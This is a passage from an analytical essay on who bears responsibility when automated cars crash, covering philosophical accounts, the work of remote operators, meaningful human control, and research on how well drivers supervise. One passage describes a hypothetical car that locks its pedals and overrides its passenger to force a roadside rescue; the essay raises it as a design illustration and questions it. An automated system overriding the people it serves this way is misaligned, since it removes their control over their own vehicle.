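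The most common reply to Matthias is that makers choose to release these systems and keep updating them. A company may be unable to predict each manoeuvre, but it can measure how often its cars make mistakes, restrict where they drive and take them off the road. Matthias anticipates part of this reply in two footnotes. In one, he grants that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without proper warnings, but he calls that a different point. In the other, he dismisses statistical knowledge of a machine's performance because it doesn't guarantee against errors.

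That dismissal is too quick, because people can be responsible for taking a risk without being able to predict the particular harm, as Köhler's point about recklessness implies.

Unpredictability is a much better excuse for the first mistake of a given kind than for later ones, as Waymo's trouble with school buses shows. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported several Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. The regulator opened an inquiry in October 2025, and a recall followed in December. On 12 January 2026 another Waymo passed a stopped bus. By then Waymo knew that its cars made this kind of mistake, even if nobody could have predicted that it would happen on that street that morning.

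The remaining cases are those Köhler treats as accidents, in which the company took due care and nobody is to blame. Matthias accepts the same result for a technician who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, where society bears the loss. The car is more troubling because a human driver who did the same thing might well have deserved blame. In that sense the gap is real, but it is much narrower than it would be if nobody could be responsible for what a learning machine does.

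### The comparison with a taxi passenger

We can test Coeckelbergh's remark that the user becomes a passenger by comparing a driverless taxi with an ordinary one. In an ordinary taxi, the passenger chooses the destination, can ask the driver to slow down and can get out early. If the driver runs a red light, nobody blames her unless she did something like urge him to hurry. A passenger in a driverless taxi makes the same kind of choices about the trip but has, if anything, less influence on the driving, since she can't ask the software to be careful. It would be strange to hold her more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi.

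Some passengers rely on this completely. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Ditto Kasendar, who fell asleep in a robotaxi on his way home from a party in Los Angeles. He remembers firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK. Wang, the drunk man whom a Chinese court jailed, had also fallen asleep with nobody at the wheel. But his car needed a driver to watch the road, while Kasendar was only a passenger.

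The comparison fits less well for someone who owns a self-driving car. An owner may decide whether to replace worn tyres, clean the sensors or set off in thick fog. She is more like someone with a chauffeur. We would not blame an employer if her chauffeur missed a red light, but we would if she had sent him out exhausted or in a car with bad brakes.

Even some of the owner's duties could move to the manufacturer. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith told the US Senate in 2026 that a badly maintained car is not necessarily defective under federal law. But an automated driving system could itself be defective if it engages on a car that should not be on the road. A manufacturer might then have to build cars that will not drive themselves on bald tyres.

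In an ordinary taxi or chauffeured car, though, another person takes on the driver's duties. The comparison explains why the user of a driverless taxi is not responsible for the driving, but it doesn't identify anyone who is.

### The company as driver

In a presentation to a Canadian audience, Smith (2019) said that companies, not humans or computers, would drive automated vehicles. In *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, Smith (2026) objected to the words "self-driving" and "driverless", telling senators that these vehicles are driven by the companies that develop and deploy them. A company drives through its machines and staff together, much as it does everything else.

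The American vehicle safety regulator once called the computer the driver in a reply to Google. Stanford CIS's *The government has officially declared that autonomous cars are their own drivers* quotes Smith as saying that this did not give computer drivers rights or responsibilities. A company, unlike a computer, can compensate a victim and explain itself to a judge, and it can also correct the same fault in all its other cars. Smith's proposal therefore supplies a party that can take on a driver's duties, which the taxi comparison lacked.

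Companies can also behave badly in ways that computers can't. *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026) describes how, in 2023, a human hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise shared video with regulators that showed the human driver's part but not the dragging, and it later paid a criminal fine. The case makes it easier to think of a company as a culprit, but the fine was for concealing what the car did, so it does not by itself establish that the company was driving.

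Smith's claim is strongest as a claim about law. He calls companies "legal subjects", and courts can fine them or make them pay. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve moral blame apart from the people in it, and calling Waymo the driver in Santa Monica does not settle that disagreement.

It can also be unclear which company is driving. The cars in Santa Monica and Austin were Jaguars, but Waymo supplied the driving system and ran the service, so Waymo was the obvious choice. If one firm builds a private car, another writes its software and the buyer's garage maintains it, "the company" could mean any of the three. Some laws deal with this by requiring a named company to be responsible for the driving.

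### Whether the driver has only moved elsewhere

Defenders of the continuity view can reply that a driverless taxi still has a human driver, who has moved from the front seat to an office. Whether they are right depends on what the remote staff do.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey put that question to seven companies, whose remote staff have varying powers. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, gives its remote staff very little power. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that they can offer information and advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. At May Mobility, remote staff may suggest or approve driving choices that take a vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour, but the vehicle's own system has to accept them.

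Tesla gives its remote staff the most control. It told the senator in a letter that they can change a vehicle's path and, as a last resort, drive it directly. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and they cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. During that time, a person in an office is driving the car, though only to get it out of an awkward spot.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who answer questions from a car's software, which can reject their advice. They do not watch any car continuously. About 70 were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Waymo told the senator that the software usually resolves its question before an agent answers. Waymo also has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February nobody had used it outside training.

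These descriptions come from the companies, which have an interest in making their cars sound independent. Waymo's staffing figures are more convincing than its assurances. It has about one agent for every 43 cars, so the agents cannot be driving them in the ordinary sense. They would also be too slow. Waymo puts the average wait for an answer at "a matter of seconds", and a car going at 17 mph covers about 23 metres in three seconds, so no agent could have braked for the girl in Santa Monica.

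But the staff sometimes make judgements that matter a great deal. In the Austin incident of 12 January, the Waymo car stopped for the school bus, and its software prompted a remote agent in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and the car drove past. No crash followed. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was loading, so the agent was not the only one to get it wrong. Here a person made the crucial judgement and the car executed it.

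The incident is the best evidence for the continuity reply. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites it to cast doubt on the companies' assurances that their systems would ignore dangerous advice. According to the report, all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene, though Waymo did tell the senator that software improvements had reduced the number of requests per mile.

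A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 gave a rough idea of what happens when the agents can't keep up. Smith told the senators that Waymo's cars sent so many requests about dead traffic lights that they overwhelmed the agents, and that the cars contributed to gridlock. Waymo had planned for single failed signals but not for a wider outage. The cars evidently relied on people for some decisions at those junctions. Still, a taxi whose driver had stopped responding would be far more likely to crash than to wait at a junction.

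So the human driver has only partly moved elsewhere. Remote staff can make a judgement the software can't when a car has stopped or has time to wait, but the software does the rest of the driving, including everything that has to happen within a second or two. Smith's account fits this mixture better than the idea that the driver now works from another place. If the company drives through both its machines and its staff, the agent's mistaken "No" and the software's failure to reject it are both part of how Waymo drove past the bus. Whether the agent also deserves personal blame depends on ordinary questions, such as how clear the picture was, how long the agent had to look at it and how well Waymo had trained its staff to recognise a school bus.

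## The case that people and systems share control

In the Austin school bus incident, the remote agent and the car's software both contributed to the mistake. Supporters of the shared-control view think much automated driving is like this. They see the continuity and replacement views as a false choice, because both assume that control passes entirely from one party to another, leaving only the question of who has it.

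### Nyholm's account of collaboration

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, without injuring anyone, and Google admitted it bore some responsibility. After a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida that May, Tesla said its customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks either response can make sense, depending on how the people and the car were working together.

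Like Köhler, he regards the car as a limited agent that is not responsible for what it does, and he compares it to a small child. The car can follow rules, and someone can stop it, take over from it or change its software. But it can't discuss its reasons, defend what it did or change its mind when criticised.

Nyholm thinks a self-driving car always collaborates with people and never acts on its own initiative. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch acts on her own initiative. If a parent tells her to rake the leaves and checks that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if the child does most of the raking. In Nyholm's view, the car is like the child raking leaves, because the traveller decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers decide how safely and by what rules the car should get there.

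A person can be responsible for the result even when the car does most of the work. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun and does nearly everything, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. The example is a good answer to the argument that the user can't be responsible simply because the car did all the driving. But it works because the adult planned the crime and could have stopped it at any time, and a car's user may not have planned what the car did or been able to stop it.

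Köhler objects that a car and its passenger need not share any intention. That counts more against the word "collaboration" than against this argument, because Nyholm assigns responsibility to whoever initiates, supervises and manages what the car does, and he could do the same if he called the car an instrument.

In the two cases that Köhler took from him, Nyholm reaches much the same verdicts: responsibility lies with the traveller who supervises the car, as Tesla claimed, but mainly with the makers when they monitor and update it. For cases in between he offers five questions. Applied to three kinds of car, they give roughly these answers:

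| Question | Supervised Level 2 car | Driverless taxi | Private car that needs no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises and controls it? | User | Company | Maker, through monitoring and updates |
| Who can start it, take over or stop it? | User | Company, though the passenger can end the trip | Owner |
| Whose taste in driving style does it follow? | Maker's, within any settings the user picks | Company's | Maker's, within any settings the owner picks |
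| Who is better placed to watch it on the road? | User | Company | Maker, if the owner is reading or asleep |
| Who understands broadly how it works? | Maker, and the user if she has learned | Company | Maker |

Nyholm adds that ownership and people's roles matter too, since not every responsibility depends on direct control. For the driverless taxi, the answer to nearly all of his questions is the company, and Smith reached the same conclusion. The private car is a harder case because its owner chooses the goal and its maker determines how the car achieves it. Nyholm admits he has not settled which of them is more responsible, or for what.

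### Whether responsibility can be divided

De Jong (2019), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, replies that this unsettled question is the main problem. Using Nyholm's questions, we can identify one person who can stop the car, another who can update it and a third who is best placed to watch it, but we still do not know how to divide responsibility among them.

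In de Jong's analysis, the owner of a self-driving car collaborates with it to get to the shop, while the programmers collaborate with it to provide a service, so owner and programmers are not necessarily on the same team. If the car crashes on the way, we can't treat them like an officer and a soldier in one chain of command, because neither was working for the other. Several firms may have written parts of the software, which makes it even harder to work out who contributed what.

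One remedy would be to announce in advance that the manufacturer's senior managers will always take the blame. De Jong draws on the philosopher John Danaher to explain why this may not work. If nobody could have anticipated the crash, people may think it unfair to blame a manager fully for a death. If we reduce the blame to be fair to the manager, it may be far too light for the harm, and the victim's family may feel that nobody has properly answered for the death. Danaher calls this a retribution gap.

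De Jong is right that a list of the people involved does not tell us how to divide responsibility. But that doesn't mean nobody is responsible, or that we always need to divide responsibility. Suppose a mechanic botches a brake repair, the driver speeds, and together these cause a crash. We can blame both without deciding on percentages, and the mechanic was no less careless because the driver was speeding. Compensation does require someone to pay a definite sum, but courts and insurers can split a bill without first agreeing on exact shares of blame.

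Her objection is much stronger when the harm was serious but each person made only a small mistake, or none. Several people's minor lapses, added together, may never make any of them seriously to blame for a death. There is also a practical danger before any crash, because if the owner and the maker each assume that the other is watching for faults, nobody may be watching.

### Meaningful human control

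A group of philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology has tried to prevent that situation through design. Their central idea, meaningful human control, came from the political debate about autonomous weapons. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control but had no detailed theory of what it was.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that meaningful control takes more than having a person somewhere in the process. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has no real say in what happens.

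In the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility, a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is that person's own. An agoraphobic man may see that someone in the street needs his help and still be unable to leave the house. He fails the first requirement, because his behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons but fails the second requirement, because someone else put that process there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapt both requirements to it.

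The first becomes **tracking**. A system tracks human reasons if it responds to the moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. Behaving well so far does not prove this, because the system must also be such that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. They give the example of a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a car that stopped for pedestrians only because they were on a striped crossing would seem safe until somebody crossed elsewhere.

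The reasons an automated car tracks may be those of designers, lawmakers or others rather than the person in the car. The car should follow the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's eccentric idea of what they require. Changing the roads can improve tracking, as can better software. If automated cars can't deal safely with cyclists, a city could give the cars a separate lane.

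The second requirement becomes **tracing**, an idea familiar from cases of drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea to several people. They require that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for its effects.

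The same person should understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for what it does. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) describes how this understanding can be split between the manufacturer and the driver of a car that sometimes drives itself. The manufacturer knows the system's limits but uses its terms and conditions to pass responsibility to the driver. The driver accepts the responsibility but badly overestimates the system, or her own ability to take over from it.

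In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in three crashes: the Florida crash, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Tesla that hit a parked police car in California that year. They concluded that the drivers could be expected to know they might be blamed, but probably did not appreciate how poorly people monitor automation. The makers knew their systems had limits and needed watching, but many companies used disclaimers to protect themselves. So neither the drivers nor the makers met the tracing condition.

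The conclusion about the makers is less secure. A company that writes a disclaimer foresees that people may blame it, so the makers would meet the tracing condition if it required only that foresight. The condition must also require them to accept the blame as legitimate, and a document drafted by a company's lawyers is weak evidence of whether its engineers do.

### Near and remote reasons

Tracking leaves open which reasons a car should respond to when they conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank these reasons by how closely they influence what the car does. Intentions to brake or steer right are the nearest, plans such as driving home are more remote, and a society's norms and values, including its traffic laws, are more remote still. Near reasons usually belong to the driver, and remote ones often belong to lawmakers or society as a whole.

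A driver can have several reasons for a single movement of the car. She may steer right to leave the motorway, so that she can get home and be rested for work the next day. The strategic, tactical and operational levels of driving cover much of this range of reasons, but Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think that defining control by these levels makes it too easy to achieve. Someone who had only chosen a destination would count as having strategic control, even if she had no idea how the car would get there.

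On their scale, the Tesla in the Florida crash was under control as far as the driver's near intentions went, because it would have slowed down if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that intention. It failed to detect the lorry crossing its path, and it neither recognised that he wasn't going to intervene nor gradually brought itself to a stop. A more capable system would have served his plan better. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control, which neither the continuity view nor the replacement view would lead us to expect.

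To show how a designer might use the scale, they suggest a rule that the car should follow the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more remote one. They imagine a car driving a man called John home late at night when it comes upon a wreck. The car begins to pull over. John doesn't feel like helping and pushes the accelerator, but the pedals and steering wheel stop responding. The car parks, calls the emergency services and tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help. It overrides his wish to get home because that wish conflicts with his legal duty to rescue, which is a more remote reason.

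Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that they are not campaigning for such cars and that another rule could give drivers more freedom. Their caution is sensible, because a more remote reason is not always a better one. A ban on stopping is more remote than a driver's intention to pull over for a passenger who is having a heart attack, but it would be terrible if the car followed the ban and kept going. Designers can use the scale to see that two reasons conflict, but they still have to decide which should take priority.

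### Scoring a Level 2 car

Tracing also needs some way of measuring it, since people understand machines to different degrees. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, describe an "evaluation cascade table" for this purpose. An assessor scores four aspects on a six-point scale, with 5 as the best score:

- **A.** whether anyone or anything is operating the car
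- **B.** how far a human is involved
- **C.** how well that person can understand and use the system
- **D.** how well that person understands their moral responsibility for it

For each of the four aspects, the assessor scores everyone who might be in control and keeps the highest score. The aspects are taken in order, and the result for each can't be higher than the result before it, so the final score is the lowest of the four. When the Delft group tried the method on a car that could drive in either manual or automated mode, the car scored 5, 4, 2 and 2, for a final score of 2 out of 5.

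Now take a woman in a Level 2 car on a motorway. She has her hands on the wheel and knows that she would be to blame for a crash, but she has never read the manual. She believes that the car will brake for anything in its lane, including a broken-down van, and it may not. The engineers who built the system know this very well, but they regard any crash as the driver's responsibility. An assessor might give them these scores, counting the software's steering and braking towards the user's score for operation:

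| Aspect | User | Engineers | Highest score | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Operation | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B. Human involvement | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C. Understanding of the system | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| D. Understanding of responsibility | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but they expose a fault in the method. If we score only the user, the result drops to 1 at the third row and stays there. If we add the engineers, it rises to 4, although nobody has learned anything or accepted more responsibility. The table combines the engineers' knowledge with the user's sense of responsibility as if one person had both, which the tracing condition was supposed to rule out.

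The assessor can easily fix this by taking the lower of each person's scores for C and D, and only then picking the best-placed person. Here both the user and the engineers get 1, so the final score is 1. The problem would not have shown up in the Delft group's own example, because the highest scores for C and D were both low.

The repaired table also shows two possible improvements. The user could learn what the car can't do, or the company could accept responsibility for what its engineers already know. Either change would give one party both kinds of understanding, though the user would also have to be able to watch the road long enough to use what she had learned.

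A score of 1 does not excuse the woman. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require someone who understands the system or is "in the position to understand" it, and a person with a clear manual in the glovebox may well be in that position. In their example, a pilot has a duty to check before flying that the aircraft's systems will let him do what he ought to do. If he neglects the check and then can't avoid a collision, we can trace his responsibility back to that neglect. Similarly, if the woman's manual included a warning that the car might not stop for a stationary vehicle, her ignorance would be largely her own fault.

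But the user has to be able to make this check. Calvert and colleagues quote a 2016 Tesla manual, which warned that "many unforeseen circumstances can impair the operation" of the system. A driver who read this would learn to be careful, but not to expect trouble with a broken-down van. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers have a duty to make the user's check reasonably easy, and that if designers fail, more of the responsibility traces back to them.

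*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) treats meaningful human control as a principle for guiding design rather than a final state, so low scores are no reason to give up on it.

### Whether the control is the user's own

Critics can accept the whole theory and still doubt that it gives the user any real control. For Santoni de Sio and colleagues, control depends mainly on whether the system's behaviour matches people's reasons, and much less on whether anyone causes that behaviour. A bus that takes a passenger safely where she wants to go seems to match her reasons quite well, yet she does not control the bus. John has a stronger complaint. He could say much the same about his car as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say about an untraceable system, which they compare to a brainwashed person whose behaviour responds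 to somebody's reasons but not to their own.

Defenders can reply that humans must have control, but the user need not be one of them. Lawmakers and designers may control John's car when he does not. I think this reply is sound, but it weakens the theory's support for the continuity view, because a car can be under meaningful human control while its user is only a passenger.

They also distinguish a driverless taxi from a bus. Tracking requires that the vehicle's behaviour would change if the relevant reasons changed. A bus stays on its route even if a passenger changes her mind, but a driverless taxi will go somewhere else if its passenger asks, within the area it serves. She therefore has some control over where the taxi goes, though none over how it responds to a red light.

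A user can also make a process her own by knowingly relying on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She can't control how the coin lands, but she chose to let it decide and can't blame the coin for the result. An owner who understands her car's limits and switches it on anyway is in a similar position. She owns the decision to rely on the car under those conditions, but it would be a stretch to say that she also owns each manoeuvre it then makes, especially if the maker changed the car's behaviour in an update the night before.

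These replies suggest a partial answer to de Jong. We can ask what each party could have changed instead of dividing responsibility for a crash into shares. If the woman whose car hit the cyclist was a taxi passenger, she could change the destination, and the company could change how the car responded to traffic lights. She might have to answer for sending the taxi somewhere it plainly should not go, but the company would be responsible for how the taxi responded to the red light. Santoni de Sio and colleagues do not claim to settle how much responsibility each person bears, and this approach will not settle it either when two people could have prevented the same mistake.

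## Whether a person who only supervises the car controls it

If the car that hit the cyclist was operating at Level 2, the woman in the front seat had a brake pedal that overrode the software. Defenders of the continuity view take this as proof that she controlled the car. They argue that she could have stopped it at any moment and let the software keep driving because it suited her.

Supporters of the replacement view reply that, besides a working brake, she needed to see the red light, realise that the car was not going to stop and press the pedal while there was still room. If people who supervise cars often can't do this in time, their control is mostly theoretical. Researchers can at least partly test this by studying how drivers behave.

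### Why watching is harder than driving

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, trace the difficulty to Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over a job and leaves a person to watch it, the person tends to disengage, rely too much on the machine and get out of practice.

Someone who is steering a car has to keep making small corrections, which requires looking at the road. Once the software makes the corrections, nothing forces her to look. Her attention tends to shrink to fit the little she has to do, an effect psychologists call mental underload. She also learns from each uneventful trip that she didn't really need to watch. Then the car meets something its software can't handle, and she has to deal with it immediately, when she isn't paying attention and is out of practice.

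A Level 2 supervisor also has to judge whether the car will respond to a hazard, which an ordinary driver doesn't. An ordinary driver who sees stationary traffic ahead brakes, but a supervisor expects the car to brake, because it has done so hundreds of times. If it doesn't, she has to decide whether it is braking late or has missed the traffic, and the car keeps moving while she decides. She could avoid the risk by always braking first, but then she would hardly be using the system.

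Sometimes the car gives the supervising driver almost no warning. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that in March 2026 the American vehicle safety regulator moved its investigation of Full Self-Driving to the last stage before a recall order. The regulator had documented crashes in which the system did not detect poor visibility until immediately before impact. The investigation covers more than three million vehicles.

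### The distance a late response uses up

At 100 km/h, a car travels about 27.8 metres every second. If the driver then brakes hard enough to lose 7 metres per second of speed each second, which is realistic on a dry road, she needs another 55 metres to stop. (The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration.)

The table adds those 55 metres to the distance the car covers before she responds. The response times, except the one in the five-second row, come from *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of research on how quickly people take over from automated driving.

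| Response time | What it represents | Distance before she responds | Total distance to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 s | Fastest average among four manufacturers | 23 m | 78 m |
| 2.72 s | Average across the studies reviewed | 76 m | 131 m |
| 3.10 s | Slowest average among four manufacturers | 86 m | 141 m |
| 5 s | An assumed slow response | 139 m | 194 m |
| 19.79 s | Slowest average in any study reviewed | 550 m | 605 m |

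Suppose a broken-down van comes into view 100 metres ahead and the car does not react to it. A driver who brakes after 0.83 seconds stops with about 22 metres to spare. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds hits the van at about 75 km/h, and one who brakes after 3.10 seconds hits it at about 86 km/h. A driver who reacts late might be able to steer around the van instead, but only if she has been watching the road closely enough to know that the next lane is clear.

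With enough warning, the same people would manage to take over comfortably. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a driving simulator experiment at Delft in which the car drove itself at 100 km/h while participants did a memory exercise. The car asked them to take over seven seconds, or 194 metres, before it would have reached a collision ahead. A driver could take five seconds to respond and still just stop in time. One with the average response time would have more than 60 metres to spare.

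The experiment is weaker evidence about real trips because participants had no time to forget that a request might come. Each person received nine requests, and each request came between 30 and 60 seconds after the automation started. The review found that people respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they are doing something mentally demanding, so no single number describes how long a takeover takes.

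These figures also overstate how well a Level 2 supervisor does, because they start from a takeover request, and at Level 2 there may not be one. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), a study of driving on real roads, points out that many Level 2 interventions have no such starting point. It instead times the driver's first action against the moment the system disengaged. That is sensible, but it captures only interventions that took place, so it would miss a driver who never noticed the van and never disengaged the system.

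The same study cites earlier work showing that a quick takeover is not necessarily safe. Someone can grab the wheel within a second and still swerve into a motorcyclist because she hasn't yet understood what is around her.

On this arithmetic, supervision seems to give a person real control over some failures but not others. If the car hesitates at an empty junction or drifts slowly towards the wrong exit, an attentive supervisor has plenty of time to correct it. If the car fails to react to a van 100 metres ahead on a motorway, she has less than two seconds to notice and brake, even if she is watching closely.

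### What Tesla owners say they do

Sina Nordhoff interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta over Zoom, for an average of 78 minutes each. Autopilot is the company's more basic driver assistance, and Full Self-Driving Beta was an earlier version of the supervised system. Suryana and colleagues analysed 99 of the interviews, leaving out four in German to avoid translation errors.

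Tesla had told Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so they had to keep their hands on the wheel, pay constant attention and be ready to act immediately. Thirty-nine people said they kept both hands on the wheel, 13 mentioned using one, and 16 said it depended on which system they were using. These figures count only the people who mentioned each habit, so we can't conclude that the rest drove without hands.

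Twenty-six people said that how alert they stayed depended on which system they were using, and 28 said the same about being ready to correct the car. They generally watched Beta closely because it drove on city streets and made mistakes. They relaxed on Autopilot, especially on quiet or familiar highways. One looked at the scenery for longer than someone actually driving could safely do. Another described using Autopilot as "enjoying the ride versus driving pretty much". A third rested their hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car prompted them.

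Other users' accounts better support the continuity view. Several said they were more attentive with the software on, because they no longer had to keep the car centred and could look further ahead or check all the mirrors. One, travelling at highway speed, noticed a piece of wood in the car's path, saw that the car was not going to avoid it and took over in time, as a supervisor is supposed to do.

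Hardly anyone seems to have denied being responsible. Nineteen people said they had to keep control and responsibility, while fewer than five shared any opposing view, too few for the researchers to count it as a theme. One person expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. But people who accept responsibility for a car can still stop watching it. Suryana and colleagues concluded that neither system fully met the tracking and tracing conditions of meaningful human control.

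The interviews don't show how often drivers looked away, because the researchers had no recordings of the driving to check the drivers' answers against. People are also bad at noticing when their minds wander. Nordhoff found the participants through Tesla groups on social media and by referral, and Tesla had chosen Beta users partly by their safety scores, so the participants were probably more enthusiastic and more careful than the average owner. This makes their admissions of inattention more convincing, because they had reason to make themselves and their cars look good.

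A few people had hung weights on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, a trick that does not fool the camera Tesla now uses. The camera can detect someone looking at a phone, but it can't easily tell when someone looking at the road is thinking about something else.

If drivers relax as a system improves, the car can become safer while they control it less. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 100 miles, and its wary user catches 99 out of 100. The user then misses one every 10,000 miles. After an update, the system makes such a mistake only every 10,000 miles, but the user has relaxed and catches only half of them, so the user misses one every 20,000 miles.

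Both sides could be right given these invented numbers. Tesla could say that the car had become twice as safe, and a supporter of the replacement view could say that the person supervising it had far less control over its mistakes.

### Feeling in control and being in control

Drivers might at least be able to tell when they are losing control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* with 24 people aged 23 to 36 in a simulator at Delft. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, they drove along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h and overtook slower vehicles while others came towards them. They could steer but not brake. In each of eight automated trials, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash.

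In half of those trials, the driver and the software both applied force to the wheel throughout, so the driver could feel where the software was steering. In the other half, the software steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over, and it resumed steering after they let go. After each trial, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how much they agreed that they had enough control.

Slower reactions went with higher ratings of feeling in control, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Confident drivers may become complacent, but that explanation doesn't fit the finding that drivers felt more in control and also reacted faster when they steered together with the software. Another possibility is that someone who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, which feels more like taking control.

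Drivers who had to fight the steering less felt that the car understood their intentions better, even though it was following a pre-recorded path and did not adapt to them. This was the only one of the researchers' 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings that came true. If there were no connection, a result this strong would turn up by chance about one time in 70, but with 15 tests there was roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one such result. The finding therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Drivers can evidently feel that a car understands them when it doesn't, which is a reason to be careful about trusting their sense of control too.

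The comparison between the two ways of steering is more reliable. When people steered together with the software, they reacted about 1.3 standard deviations faster and kept a longer time margin before a possible collision with the motorcyclist. This supports the shared-control view, because designers can give the human something to do continuously, and a person who is already steering is better prepared than one who is waiting to start.

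But the experiment can't show how attention fades over months of use. Each automated trial lasted less than two minutes, the software failed in every one, and the researchers had told participants that it might cause collisions. Most participants were students or academics, and nobody was in real danger. As George and colleagues say, the ratings show whether drivers felt in control, and a driver can feel in control while having little power over the outcome.

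### Who drivers think is in charge

A supervisor also has to know that she is supervising. In *Who's in charge?*, Novakazi, Johansson and colleagues (2020) studied this on public roads around San Francisco in June 2019. Novakazi was a doctoral student at Volvo Cars, and the team used a modified Volvo XC90. The car had a real Level 2 system and an apparent Level 4 system, which was actually a test driver with hidden controls in the back seat.

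The researchers told 20 drivers, in writing and in person, what each mode did and who was responsible while it was on. The drivers then spent about 90 minutes in rush-hour traffic. They could use Level 2 whenever they liked, but the car offered Level 4 only in dense traffic. When they accepted, the steering wheel locked, the instrument display changed and apps such as YouTube became available on the central screen. When the traffic cleared, they had up to a minute to take over.

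In interviews afterwards, only two of the 20 participants said, as the researchers had, that the driver was responsible at Level 2 and the vehicle at Level 4. Most felt responsible in both modes. Ten mentioned still being in the driver's seat at Level 4, and four mentioned being able to switch the system on and off. At Level 2, some people found the steering so good that they didn't think they needed to intervene, and until a sound went off, many overlooked the icon that meant they should keep their hands on the wheel.

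The low score probably exaggerates how confused the drivers were. The researchers asked about felt responsibility, which included moral and legal obligations. Someone who said a driver is always responsible for her car may have known that the car was steering. Her answer conflicts with the researchers' definition, but it may not show that she would have made a dangerous mistake.

The more worrying mistake is feeling less responsible at Level 2, because the car still needs its driver there. The researchers do not say how many people made this mistake. They studied people's first experience of the systems, so they can't tell whether the confusion would have disappeared after a month or people would have become more relaxed.

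The Level 4 results are also a problem for the continuity view, because people felt responsible for the car even though its steering wheel had locked and someone else was secretly driving it. So a user's sense that she is still the driver doesn't prove that she is.

### What Tesla tells its customers

Most drivers learn about their role from the company that sold them the car, and Tesla's messages about that role are inconsistent. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a video Tesla posted in July of Lois, a 93-year-old from San Diego, using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to run errands and visit her family. In March, Tesla reposted a video of an 87-year-old woman trying the system in a Cybertruck and told viewers that it "can give you back your freedom". Musk, the company's chief executive, has said that Tesla's self-driving makes travel safer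 for older people.

Tesla says on its support page that the driver must monitor the road and that none of the system's features can replace an attentive driver. According to Osmonbekov, Tesla added "Supervised" to the name after California regulators alleged that the company had misled buyers about what the software could do.

Brian White, a lawyer who handles crash cases, told Osmonbekov that the older people who would benefit most from a self-driving car are often the least able to supervise one. Researchers at the University of Iowa found that drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals. The lead author thought declining vision or slower reactions might explain this, and supervising a car through a traffic light also depends on sight and reaction speed.

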